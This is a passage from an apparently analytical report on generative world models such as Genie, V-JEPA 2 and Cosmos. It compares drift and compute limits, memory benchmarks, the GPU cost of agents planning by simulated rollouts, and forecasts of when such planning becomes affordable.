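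| Genie 3, for testers (August 2025) | A few minutes | Largely consistent for several minutes, visual memory of about one |
| Genie 3, for subscribers (January 2026) | 60 seconds | No separate figure |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Around a minute | Scenes consistent for up to two minutes |

Errors limited Genie 2's rollouts before cost did. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* describes Genie 2's 60-second limit as theoretical, because the model usually started to go wrong well before then. Genie 3 could reportedly run for several minutes before it produced visible faults.

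If that is right, drift doesn't explain why the public version of Genie 3 stopped at 60 seconds. Cost is a plausible explanation. In the heise online interview *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Parker-Holder said each key press goes to a cluster of TPUs (Google's AI chips), which computes the next frame and sends it back with as little delay as possible. The cluster has to be ready throughout the session, even while the user stands still.

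How much money a time limit saves depends on how much of its history the model attends to. If Genie attends only to a fixed window, ten one-minute sessions need as much compute as one ten-minute session, and the limit saves money only by cutting off people who have lost interest. If it attends to everything, the ten-minute session needs ten times as many attention comparisons as the ten short sessions combined. Google hasn't published enough about Genie's design to tell which case is closer.

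The limit may also have protected quality. Genie 3's visual memory reached back about a minute, so a user whose session ended at 60 seconds would rarely have returned to a place that was no longer in memory. Restarting clears the stored history and the accumulated errors. But according to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, users who started again with the same prompts when the timer ran out might get a different world.

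The figures for Genie 4 conflict. Gangwar reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, but Google's page on Genie 4 gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. Google had credited Genie 3 with several minutes, so Gangwar's one-minute figure for it is probably the length of its visual memory or of its public sessions. Google opened Genie 4 to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

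On its Genie 4 page, Google acknowledges that visual details and objects can drift, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around the scene. In *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) collected examples that viewers had spotted in Google's footage. A castle tower changes from square to round within about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet although Google's prompt specified none. Google shortened the sequences, so 11 seconds of footage may cover a longer stretch of play, and nobody counted the scenes without faults. Still, these errors occurred within sessions that the hardware could already support.

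### Plausible frames and remembered places

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models on more than 1,040 cases. In the tests with camera controls, the camera moves until an object is out of view, waits, and then retraces its path. Most of the leading models drifted more and lost more of the earlier scene as the video got longer. In one example, the camera passes through the dust of an explosion and finds a street of undamaged houses. Each frame looks plausible, but the model hasn't carried over the damage.

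A model can do well on such a test by hardly moving the camera, since it then has nothing to remember. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine two numbers, the share C of cases in which the challenge actually took place and the average consistency S in those cases:

score = 2SC / (S + C)

A model with 0.95 consistency that takes up only a fifth of the challenges scores 0.33, while a simple average of the two numbers would be 0.58.

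*R2M-Bench* (2026), which has 300 cases, addresses a related problem by comparing each return to a place with other moments in the same video. Suppose a frame from the return is 0.70 similar to the first view, and a frame from mid-journey, when the camera was elsewhere, is 0.65 similar. Most of the 0.70 then reflects how alike the whole video looks, and only the extra 0.05 suggests memory of the place.

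Coming back once is easier than coming back repeatedly. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMemBench*, had nine models turn the camera away and back up to three times, and compared every return with the first view. Consistency fell with each return, even when they counted only returns in which the camera had actually reached the right position. Turning left and right and then up and down lowered the score for the surroundings by a further 0.152. (The benchmark's scores for people and objects run from 0 to 1.)

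Zhou and colleagues also tested whether events continue while out of view. HY-WorldPlay scored best on all seven measures of how well people, objects and surroundings stayed the same, but it started only 31.7 percent of the events it was supposed to show. Its consistency may come partly from keeping the world still, a tendency Zhang and colleagues had also reported in models with strong spatial consistency.

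All these failures appear in short videos, which run for 20 to 35 seconds in WorldMemBench and about 25 seconds in MBench. None of the 14 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues compare uses videos longer than a minute, so they can't measure how well a model remembers a place after ten minutes. Yang and colleagues tested DecMem a little further, and its squared error nearly tripled between about frame 120 and frame 800.

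### The price of a better memory

A model could avoid forgetting by keeping everything in memory, but for the larger Wan, each minute of 720p video would fill nine H100s per user. Models forget partly because their developers can't afford a longer memory, so cost and errors are hard to separate.

But a bigger memory isn't always better. Zhou and colleagues changed only which past frames a single model could attend to. Attending to recent frames and earlier frames of the same view was faster than attending to the full history, and gave better results on most memory measures. In DecMem's experiments, selecting from the past also worked better than attending to all of it. Choosing the right frames reduces both cost and errors, at least in half-minute videos.

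Stored frames also preserve mistakes. If the model generated a tower with the wrong shape, retrieving that frame later reproduces the wrong shape. The world is then consistent but wrong. That is more acceptable in a fantasy castle than in a simulation of a real building.

Some systems build an explicit 3D model of the scene and generate new views from it. Yang and colleagues point out that these systems depend on accurate geometry estimates, and that errors in those estimates also accumulate. A fixed 3D model can keep the houses on a street in place, but it has to change if one of them is destroyed. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that worlds generated frame by frame are more dynamic than those that rely on a 3D model.

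### Which limit comes first

For a talking character, cost ends the rollout before errors do. The character never returns to an earlier location, so the model doesn't have to redraw one consistently, while Runway has to pay for the GPUs regardless of picture quality.

Simulated driving can also work within today's error limits if the scenes are short. Parker-Holder told heise online that Waymo uses the same underlying model as Genie to simulate rare events, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. A 20-second scene in which the car never turns back needs little memory of places, so the total cost depends mainly on how many scenes and cameras the developers want. Events outside the camera's view are still a weak point, because a lorry that passes behind a building has to reappear on the other side.

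When a user or a simulated robot explores a place and returns to it, errors end the rollout before cost does. The errors appear within half a minute in current benchmarks, and spending more on the same model wouldn't remove them. Public services such as Project Genie probably face both limits. Cost is the likelier reason Genie 3 stops at 60 seconds there, but drift would be a growing problem in any longer session.

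A persistent game is the hardest case, because players expect the world to be the same the next day. Popular AI contrasts Genie 4 with a conventional game engine, which records whether a door is locked and doesn't have to work it out again when the player returns. That record takes up a few bytes, while a video model has to recover it from a history of many gigabytes. Keeping such facts in a separate program would take less computing and be more reliable. Genie 4 has a limited form of this, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a requested event into steps, follows the generated scene and adjusts the steps when the user intervenes.

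## How much does it cost an agent to plan by simulating futures?

An agent that plans needs many short rollouts for every decision, because it has to compare what would happen under different actions, while a user exploring a generated world needs only one long rollout. Drift matters less over a few seconds, but the total compute grows with the number of rollouts.

### The planning loop

Suppose a robot arm has a camera image of the table and a picture of the goal, in which the gripper is touching a cup. The planner proposes many possible action sequences, and the world model generates a rollout for each. The planner scores each rollout by how close its last state comes to the goal picture, then proposes new sequences similar to the best ones. After several such rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

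Planners often refine the proposals with the cross-entropy method. Say the gripper should move 6 cm to the right, and the first five guesses are −4, 0, 3, 5 and 8 cm. The planner keeps the best two, 5 and 8, and draws the next guesses around their average, 6.5, with a narrower spread. If those are 5, 6, 6.5, 7.5 and 8, the best two are 6 and 6.5, and the average moves to 6.25. Real planners do this for several joints and time steps at once, with hundreds of guesses per round.

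The cost of one decision is then

candidates × refinement rounds × steps ahead × cost of one simulated step

Extra candidates mainly add expense rather than delay, because different GPUs can simulate them at the same time. But each refinement round needs the scores from the previous one, and each step in an ordinary rollout needs the state before it. Extra rounds and longer horizons therefore delay the robot's next action, however many GPUs it has.

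### An upper-end example

Runway Characters needs four H100s to generate video in real time. It only animates faces, but it can stand in for a high-quality world model of the same size. An agent that scores 64 two-second futures once a second has to generate 128 seconds of video every second, which would take 512 H100s and cost about $1,500 an hour. With five refinement rounds per decision, it would need 2,560 H100s.

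Even then, the robot would act on an image at least two seconds old, because a model that runs at real-time speed takes two seconds to generate a two-second future. Adding GPUs to each stream wouldn't fix this, because Runway's model gains little speed beyond four.

The easiest way to reduce compute is to try fewer candidates. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, *LeWAM* (2026) found no consistent gain from more than eight candidates, and success stopped rising after five refinement rounds while planning time kept growing. LeWAM improves each candidate by gradient descent, so a planner that samples at random may need more. Using eight candidates would cut the example from 512 H100s to 64.

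Halving the video's height and width leaves a quarter of the tokens. That would bring the total to about 16 H100s, but only if each GPU runs several of the smaller futures together. Batching the full-size video would help little, because a single stream already keeps Runway's GPUs busy.

A smaller model also reduces the number of chips needed. NVIDIA's Cosmos simulator for robot arms needs about 0.6 GPU-hours to generate an hour of video at 640 by 352, so simulating 64 two-second futures every second would take about 77 GB300 chips. Simulating eight would take about 10, which is still a lot of hardware for one robot.

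### V-JEPA 2 against a video generator

A planner can score predicted futures in compressed form, without generating video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 has an encoder that turns each camera image into a grid of 256 tokens. A second network, with about 300 million parameters, takes those tokens and an action and predicts the tokens of the next image. The planner then compares the predicted tokens with those of a goal image.

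*V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares this planner with one built on an earlier Cosmos video model with 7 billion parameters, which has to denoise each predicted image. Both planners controlled a real robot arm using the cross-entropy method on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Each success rate below comes from ten trials.

| | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos video model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates × rounds × steps ahead | 800 × 10 × 1 | 80 × 10 × 1 |
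| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Time per simulated step | 2 milliseconds | 300 milliseconds |
| Reaching a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasping a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasping a box | 20% | 20% |
| Picking up and placing a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Picking up and placing a box | 50% | 0% |

The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives V-JEPA 2's speed advantage as about 15 times, which is the ratio of planning times per action. V-JEPA 2 also tried ten times as many candidates, so each simulated step was about 150 times faster.

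The comparison probably overstates V-JEPA 2's advantage in success rate. Its developers adapted the Cosmos model to the robot, in what they believed was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and the video planner's 80 candidates may have been too few. Video models have also become much faster since. Each V-JEPA 2 step covers a quarter of a second of robot time and takes 2 milliseconds to compute, so the model runs 125 times faster than real time. The newer Cosmos robot simulator runs about 1.7 times faster than real time on a much more powerful chip. V-JEPA 2 is still about 75 times faster, although the Cosmos video is larger and shows far more detail.

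Simulating the 64 two-second futures would require 512 steps, which would take about one second on one RTX 4090 at V-JEPA 2's speed. This assumes that later steps take no longer than the first, which is optimistic because each step attends to the ones before it.

Sixteen seconds per action is still slow. Picking up an object and placing it took 18 actions, so the robot spent nearly five minutes planning. With the video model, it would have spent more than an hour. The planner also looked only one step ahead, and it completed the task because people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, the first showing the gripper holding the object.

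### How far ahead to look

Looking one step ahead takes little compute, but a short rollout gives a planner limited information about a distant goal. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested this in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, using simulated manipulation tasks that take an expert between 16 and 53 steps. With five-step rollouts, their models could reliably distinguish expert actions from random ones only when the target was at most five to ten steps away. Making the prediction network 81 times larger didn't extend that range.

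When the simulator itself replaced the world model, every prediction was exact, but success still fell from 92 to 41 percent when the target was twenty steps away instead of five. Prediction errors therefore can't explain the drop. The planner scores a rollout by its distance from the goal, and good plans don't always reduce that distance at first. For example, a gripper may have to move away from the target to get around an object before grasping it.

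For distant goals, planning once with a five-step rollout succeeded in 23 percent of attempts, and replanning from new images raised this to 30 percent. Rolling out all the way to the goal raised it to 47 percent. The full version of that planner used six times as much compute, but longer rollouts helped more than replanning even when the compute was equal. Planning toward nearby intermediate goals worked best, succeeding in 76 percent of attempts with five-step rollouts, which take little compute. However, those goals came from an expert's recording of the same task, and a robot working alone would need another model to propose them.

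Planning further ahead takes less computation if the model can skip the steps in between. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a compact model to predict the final state directly from the current image and a complete action sequence. To test N candidate sequences in each of I rounds, looking H steps ahead, an ordinary planner needs (N × I + 1) × H predictions, where the extra 1 is a final check of the averaged plan. Fast-JEPA needs H + N × I predictions, plus H calls to a small network that proposes the first plan. With 64 candidates, five rounds and eight steps, Fast-JEPA makes 328 predictions instead of 2,568.

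Across four simple simulated tasks, Fast-JEPA planned in 10.9 milliseconds on average and succeeded 96.5 percent of the time. LeWM, an earlier planner that simulated every step, took 730 milliseconds and succeeded 82.4 percent of the time. Much of the improvement in success may come from the better first plan. GC-IDM, which learns to choose actions from the current state and the goal, reached 96.3 percent. Because Fast-JEPA evaluates only the final state, it can't penalise a plan for knocking over a glass on the way.

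### Video models as planners

Compact planners have mostly worked on tabletop tasks where the goal is given as a picture. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested whether ordinary video generators could help an agent with more varied tasks. A base policy, usually a vision-language model, proposed several plans, the video model simulated them, and the agent chose one and carried it out before planning again. These closed-loop tests are harder than judging clips because small errors can accumulate when an agent repeatedly acts on predictions, as *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) points out.

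| Task | Success without a world model | Success with the best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the place shown in a photo | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Robot manipulation | 44.5% | 46.5% |

Video models helped much more with moving around than with handling objects. Turning a camera mostly changes the viewpoint, while grasping depends on contact and friction, which video models often get wrong. The gain also depended on the agent's starting ability. A weaker manipulation policy improved from 24.0 to 44.7 percent, about the level the stronger one had reached without a video model.

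When one model with 1.5 billion parameters increased its simulations from 3 to 11 per attempt, its success at identifying objects rose from 53.4 to 61.0 percent, a gain of 7.6 points for 3.7 times as much simulation. A model with 14 billion parameters reached 62.6 percent, so a ninefold increase in size added less than two points. Better-looking video didn't reliably lead to more success. It mattered more whether the video showed the action the agent had asked for, and extra training on recorded actions improved this.

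### Models that predict video and actions together

Many 2026 robot models, often called world action models, use one network to generate both the robot's next movements and a video of the results. Cosmos Policy, from NVIDIA and Stanford, also estimates the value, or how likely the task is to succeed from the predicted state. It can act directly or plan by generating several action sequences and choosing the one with the highest value.

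According to *Cosmos Policy* (2026), acting directly takes 0.95 seconds of computing on one H100 for every two seconds of robot movement. Planning with eight candidates takes 4.9 seconds on eight H100s, about 41 times as much GPU time. At $3 per GPU-hour, an hour of movement would cost about $59 with planning, compared with $1.40 without it. The robot stands still while it plans, so it would move less than a third of the time.

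Most of that work goes into scoring the predicted futures. For each candidate, the model takes 10 denoising steps to produce the actions, 15 to predict three versions of the future, and 75 to estimate the value of each future five times. Repeating the estimate reduces the effect of any one error.

Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks, putting candies in a bowl and putting a candy in a resealable bag. The developers first had to train the model further on 648 recorded attempts, because demonstrations rarely include failures.

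Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (*Beyond Visual Quality*, 2026) found much smaller gains with the same model in a simulated kitchen. They took 48 moments from its attempts, generated 16 candidate actions at each, and played every candidate through to the end. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, and always choosing the best candidate would have succeeded 79.2 percent of the time, so better selection among the model's own proposals could add at most about ten percentage points.

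In complete runs with four candidates per decision, the best scoring method raised success only from 65.9 to 66.8 percent, a gain that could be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues used the model's original value estimates, without the extra training on recorded attempts, which may explain some of the difference from the candy tasks.

At 42 of the 48 moments, all 16 candidates succeeded or all 16 failed, so no scoring method could have changed the outcome. A planner that could recognise the other six in advance would need about an eighth of the compute. None of these studies shows how to do that, and scoring often failed to distinguish between candidates anyway. One vision-language model, asked to rate progress, gave all the candidates the same score at 79 percent of decisions.

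### Does imagining the future help at all?

World action models can also generate a single future, without comparing alternatives, and use it to guide their movements. This takes less computation than searching, but denoising the video still takes up most of the running time. To test whether generating the video was worthwhile, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model in *Fast-WAM* to predict both video and actions, then removed the video prediction at run time.

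Fast-WAM, which chooses its movements without imagining the future, succeeded 91.8 percent of the time on a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks. Two versions that did imagine the future scored 90.6 and 91.3 percent. On a real robot, Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose its movements, and the slowest version took 810. When video was left out of training, success fell to 83.8 percent on the benchmark and to 10 percent when a real robot had to fold towels. Video prediction therefore seemed to help mainly during training.

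But those tests used tasks like the ones in training. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, compared the same kinds of model under less familiar conditions. On familiar tasks, models with and without an imagined future were again nearly equal, at 97.8 and 96.9 percent. The differences appeared elsewhere:

| | Generates the future video | Ignores the future | One pass over noise |
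|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lighting, camera, layout and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks, seen only on video | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Time per set of movements | 287 ms | 62 ms | 75 ms |

The last column is their method, Simple-WAM. It gives the video network pure noise in place of the future frames and runs it once, without turning the noise into video. The part of the model that chooses movements then takes the network's internal activations as input. This single pass gives only a rough average of the possible futures, but that seems to be enough for choosing movements. When Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary model for more than one of its ten denoising steps, the nine later steps added at most 1.8 points.

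Similarly, cutting Cosmos Policy's denoising from five steps to one lowered its success rate in the simulated kitchen only from 67.1 to 66.4 percent, and reduced the time per set of movements from 0.61 to 0.16 seconds. When trained without any future prediction, the model succeeded only 44.4 percent of the time.

Two other designs still do some prediction at run time but avoid most of the delay. GlanceWAM generates occasional future images separately from the control loop, so the robot doesn't wait for them. *GlanceWAM* (2026) attributes a 7.8 percent gain to these images in the simulated kitchen, where the test objects never appear in training. LAWA, described in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026), predicts short codes for the coming changes in the scene instead of generating images.

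None of these models compares alternative futures, so their low cost doesn't show that planning by search has become cheap.

### Paying once

An agent can also use the world model before it starts work, by practising in generated rollouts to learn which actions lead to reward. It then chooses actions with an ordinary policy network, without generating rollouts.

Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, learns this way. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned Minecraft from recorded play and from practice inside its world model, without playing the real game during training, and it sometimes obtained diamonds when tested. Google DeepMind has also tried its game-playing agent SIMA 2 in unfamiliar worlds generated by Genie 3. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) advertises a commercial world model for uses such as training agents, producing extra training data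 and testing robot policies.

Simulated practice becomes cheaper than planning if the agent works for long enough. A planner that scores eight two-second futures every second uses 16 hours of simulated video per hour of work. If a policy needs 10,000 hours of simulated practice (an assumed figure), the practice costs as much as 625 hours of planning, whatever the price of the simulator. With the Cosmos robot-arm model, at $5 per GPU-hour, each would cost about $30,000. A single robot would work 625 hours in about 16 working weeks, while a fleet of a thousand robots sharing one policy would reach that total in less than an hour.

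The trained policy can handle only the kinds of goals and situations it practised, though, while a planner can use a new goal picture immediately. A policy can also learn to exploit the world model's mistakes. If a generated cup sticks to the gripper more easily than a real one, the policy may learn a careless grip that works only in simulation.

The two approaches also combine well. *V-JEPA 2* suggests training a policy in the world model's imagination and starting the search from the policy's output. Alrasheed and colleagues similarly used a compact world model to choose among eight actions proposed by a policy trained on demonstrations, and success across 16 tasks rose from 65 to 77 percent.

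### Conventional simulators

A conventional physics simulator needs far less computing time than either kind of world model when someone has already built the scene. It updates the positions and speeds of the objects, often a few hundred numbers, and modern versions can simulate thousands of robots at once on one GPU. If a GPU simulated 4,000 robots in real time, 10,000 hours of practice would take 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with about 6,000 for the Cosmos model. Rendering realistic camera images would narrow the gap, but a policy that takes joint positions as input doesn't need them.

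Most of the effort in using a conventional simulator goes into building it, because somebody has to specify the shape, weight and friction of every object. He et al. argue that video models can learn interactions that are hard to write down as equations, such as how fluids move. A learned model can also start from a photograph of a kitchen that nobody has modelled.

For now, conventional simulators are also the standard for judging learned ones. *WorldArena* (2026), for example, compares a robot policy's success rate in a world model with its rate in the RoboTwin simulator. If the two rates differ, a policy trained in the world model may learn the wrong behavior.

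### Pixels or compact representations

Pixel models and models that don't generate pixels can both learn from the large supply of unlabelled video, so that supply alone is not a reason to prefer pixel models, though their supporters cite it. *World Models* describes how a realistic simulator that responds to actions could draw on this video to help make up for the shortage of robot demonstrations. V-JEPA 2, which doesn't generate pixels, also learned from unlabelled video first, and then needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to learn the effects of actions.

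A clearer advantage of generated video is that people can inspect it. An engineer can see the gripper miss the cup in a video rollout, but can't read V-JEPA 2's prediction, which is a grid of numbers. Existing vision-language models can also judge the video, so the goal can be an instruction in words. But their judgements aren't always useful, as the identical scores in Yuan and colleagues' tests show.

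The main argument for compact representations, apart from saving compute, is that most of a picture doesn't matter to the task. A pixel model has to draw all the moving leaves outside the window, even though a compact model can learn to ignore them. But a compact model can also lose something that matters, like a thin cable on the table, and then the planner can't take the cable into account.

Calling V-JEPA 2's representation "compact" is slightly misleading, because it uses about 360,000 numbers for a 256-by-256 image that itself has about 197,000. The model's predictions take little compute because the numbers form only 256 tokens, and a fairly small network processes them in one pass, without denoising.

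Simple-WAM falls between the two camps because it learns by predicting video but doesn't generate any when it acts. Its results suggest that a robot can keep much of the benefit of learning from pixels without the computation needed to generate them. However, Zhou and colleagues tested this on only one video model, with 5 billion parameters, and leave open whether the finding holds for larger models or for models with extensive robot training.

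## What do these costs imply for forecasts of planning agents built on world models?

An agent that compares 64 two-second futures every second would need about 512 H100s with a video model as large as Runway's, but perhaps only one consumer graphics card with V-JEPA 2. Because the hardware requirements differ so much, a forecast about agents that plan with world models is of little use unless it specifies the kind of model. Most published forecasts don't specify it.

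### Who expects what, and by when

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, ties his forecast most closely to planning. In January 2025 he predicted that a new type of AI architecture, far more capable than existing ones, would emerge within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030, according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). He argues that people can plan because they can predict the consequences of their actions. Fortune (2026) reports that he wants models to predict at a more abstract level than pixels, which would also keep their compute low.

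His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round from investors including Nvidia, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI has not announced a product. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

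Google DeepMind's forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years. By October he expected it in two to three, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Parker-Holder and Fruchter called world models a "key stepping stone" to AGI when they announced Genie 3, and Google used the same phrase for Genie 4. But Hassabis's forecast doesn't depend on agents planning with Genie, and Google has given no separate date for such agents. In April he named compute as the biggest bottleneck to AGI, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), which doesn't give an amount of compute.

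喻 (2026) reports in *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* that Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie simulates the result. In a demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon broke an instruction into steps, and Genie 4 generated video of a humanoid robot carrying them out to play a board game. Genie was illustrating Gemini's plan, whereas a planner in the sense used here would have generated several versions and picked one.

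Runway expects simulation to speed up trial and error enormously, but gives no date. NVIDIA publishes the speed of its Cosmos simulators on particular chips, which helps in estimating costs but isn't a forecast. OpenAI moved its Sora team to world models for robotics, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* gives no target date. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models, so at least one company with limited GPUs has compared video models directly with software agents and preferred the agents.

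Buyers also expect world models to be valuable. AMD agreed in September to pay about $8.2 billion in shares for World Labs, and the carmaker Rivian bought Third Dimension, a world-model start-up, to help develop and test its self-driving systems. The deals don't show when world models will become valuable, or for what kind of planning.

The sceptics mostly question whether world models will work. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that nobody has settled what a world model should model, or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce general intelligence (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). The TechRadar opinion piece *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that convincing simulations are still far from human-level intelligence.

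None of these forecasts appears to estimate the compute that planning would need. No forecasting platform or institute appears to have asked when agents will plan with world models.

### Nine halvings

To go from 512 GPUs per agent to one, the cost has to halve nine times, since 512 is 2⁹. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would fall from about $1,500 an hour to $3.

*Trends in AI* (2026), which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November, estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, chips alone would take about 15 years, until about 2042, to deliver nine doublings, or about a 500-fold improvement.

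Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nine doublings would take over a century at the slower rate and nine years at the faster one. The longer record supports a rate in between. Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or one every 1.7 years. An older Epoch AI estimate of the doubling time for machine-learning GPUs was 2.07 years.

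Language model prices have fallen much faster than chip prices. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 per year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, compared classes of model instead of fixed scores and found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

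| Trend, if it continued alone | Time to halve the cost | Time for nine halvings |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.7 years (range 1.4 to 2.3) | 15 years (13 to 21) |
| Machine-learning GPUs, older estimate | 2.07 years | 19 years |
| Price of mid-tier language models | 1.55 years | 14 years |
| Price of economy language models | 1.10 years | 10 years |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score, slowest case | 3.8 months | 2.8 years |
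| Price of GPT-4's level on science questions | 2.3 months | 1.7 years |

The rows can't be combined, because language model prices already reflect cheaper chips.

The fast price declines in the bottom rows may not apply to world models. The price of reaching a fixed score with a language model falls quickly partly because small models come to match what only large ones could do before. The same could happen with simulation, and in the World-in-World tests a small video model did nearly as well as one nine times its size. But language model providers also save money by serving many users on each GPU, which Runway can't do. Epoch AI also warns that the fastest price drops are recent and may not last.

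A planning agent may also need a better simulator than today's, and the price of a fixed score doesn't show how fast a better simulator will get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that higher scores required larger models and longer reasoning, which offset the falling price per unit of performance and sometimes outweighed it. If the same happens with world models, the simulator a robot needs could cost as much in 2030 as the one it would use now.

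Hassabis's and LeCun's forecast periods both end by about 2030. Three more years of the chip trend would cut the example's cost by a factor of 3.4, to about $450 an hour. That is still far too expensive for most robots, so cheaper chips alone won't make search through high-quality video routine by then. But neither forecast requires such search, and LeCun's approach is designed to avoid generating pixels.

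### Savings that have already been used

The 512-GPU figure already includes the largest saving so far, the cut from 100 passes to 4 through distillation. That saving was worth 4.6 halvings, or about eight years of the chip trend. A model needs at least one pass, so going from four to one offers at most two more halvings. It would probably offer less, since StreamDiffusionV2 became only 1.9 times faster when it made that change. Runway's stream already uses 8-bit arithmetic, so moving to 4 bits would offer about one more halving, with some change to the picture.

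There is more room to reduce the planner's requirements. Generating eight small futures instead of 64 full-size ones would need only about 16 H100s, and using a single denoising pass might bring that to eight or nine. Chips would then need only about three more doublings, which would take five years and move the date from 2042 to about 2032. But nobody has shown that futures this small and rough would still help a robot choose well, and each of these cuts can also be made only once.

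Compact planners are still improving quickly. *LeWAM* plans 32.3 times faster than earlier planners of the same family. That is five halvings of planning time, which would take more than eight years at the chip trend. It also raised success from 28.6 to 89.7 percent on tasks that involve a lot of contact, and from 10.9 to 46.2 percent on long tasks. More than half of attempts at long tasks still fail, and cheaper compute probably wouldn't fix that, because LeWAM gained little from trying more than eight candidates.

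### How much delay and cost each use can bear

The example costs $1,500 an hour because the robot makes 3,600 decisions an hour. Each decision requires generating 128 seconds of video, which takes 512 GPU-seconds and costs 43 cents. With five rounds of refinement, each decision would cost $2.13.

Even if the price halved nine times, a real-time video model would still be too slow for a robot that has to decide in under a second. Such robots will more likely use policies that act directly, or compact planners such as Fast-JEPA.

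The number of halvings such a robot needs also depends on what its work is worth. If an hour of the work is worth $30 and the owner will spend $10 of it on compute, the full example would need 7.3 halvings, which take about 12 years at the chip trend. The 16-GPU version, at $48 an hour, would need 2.3, or about four years.

Slow planning is already affordable. Before moving an instrument that costs $5,000 to replace, a laboratory robot could spend a minute and about $13 simulating 64 possible futures, each a minute long. If the robot made one ordinary 43-cent decision every ten minutes, planning would cost less than $3 an hour, provided that other customers used the GPUs in between. Accuracy is a greater concern, because current models often lose track of a scene within half a minute.

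Training in simulation has no deadline. At $12 an hour, 10,000 hours of video from a model as expensive as Runway's would cost $120,000. That is a modest sum for a robotics company, so cost is not a good reason to doubt forecasts about training and testing robots in generated worlds, which are the main uses Runway advertises.

Software agents may not need video at all. A coding agent can copy a project, try a change and run the tests to see the real outcome. It needs predictions only for actions it can't undo, such as emailing a customer. Predicting in words isn't always cheap. On Claude Opus 5.5, writing 64 predictions of 500 tokens each would cost 64 cents, more than the 64 video futures, though the real gap is uncertain because this compares a list price with bare GPU rental. Eight predictions would cost 8 cents.

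Text predictions may also be less reliable for physical situations. 蒋 describes a 2024 study in which a language model trained on New York taxi directions gave reasonable routes but did badly when asked to make detours. Current models are much more capable, but the study shows why LeCun and others want agents to learn from more than text.

### What should move a forecast

Forecasts should move earlier if a compact planner completes long tasks on real robots without people supplying the intermediate goals. Neither V-JEPA 2 nor the planner that Alrasheed and colleagues tested found its own intermediate goals. A planner that did would remove the main obstacle that more compute doesn't address.

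A planner that planned only when necessary would also bring the date forward. In Yuan and colleagues' simulated kitchen, this would allow an eightfold saving, equal to three halvings, or about five years of the chip trend.

For video planners, the most useful evidence would be success rates on the same tasks with one denoising pass and with many. If planners chose actions equally well with one pass, forecasters could use the lower figure of eight or nine GPUs. A longer or more realistic demonstration from Google or Runway should change a forecast much less, because it doesn't show whether the agent made better decisions.

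Forecasts should move later if chip performance per dollar falls back to growing at 6 percent a year, or if useful world models need a long memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that computing performance doubled every 1.44 to 1.69 years, but memory size and bandwidth took 3.32 years or more to double. At 3.32 years each, nine doublings would take about 30 years. These figures are per chip, not per dollar, but they suggest that a model that must store and search a long history will get cheaper more slowly than one that mostly does arithmetic.

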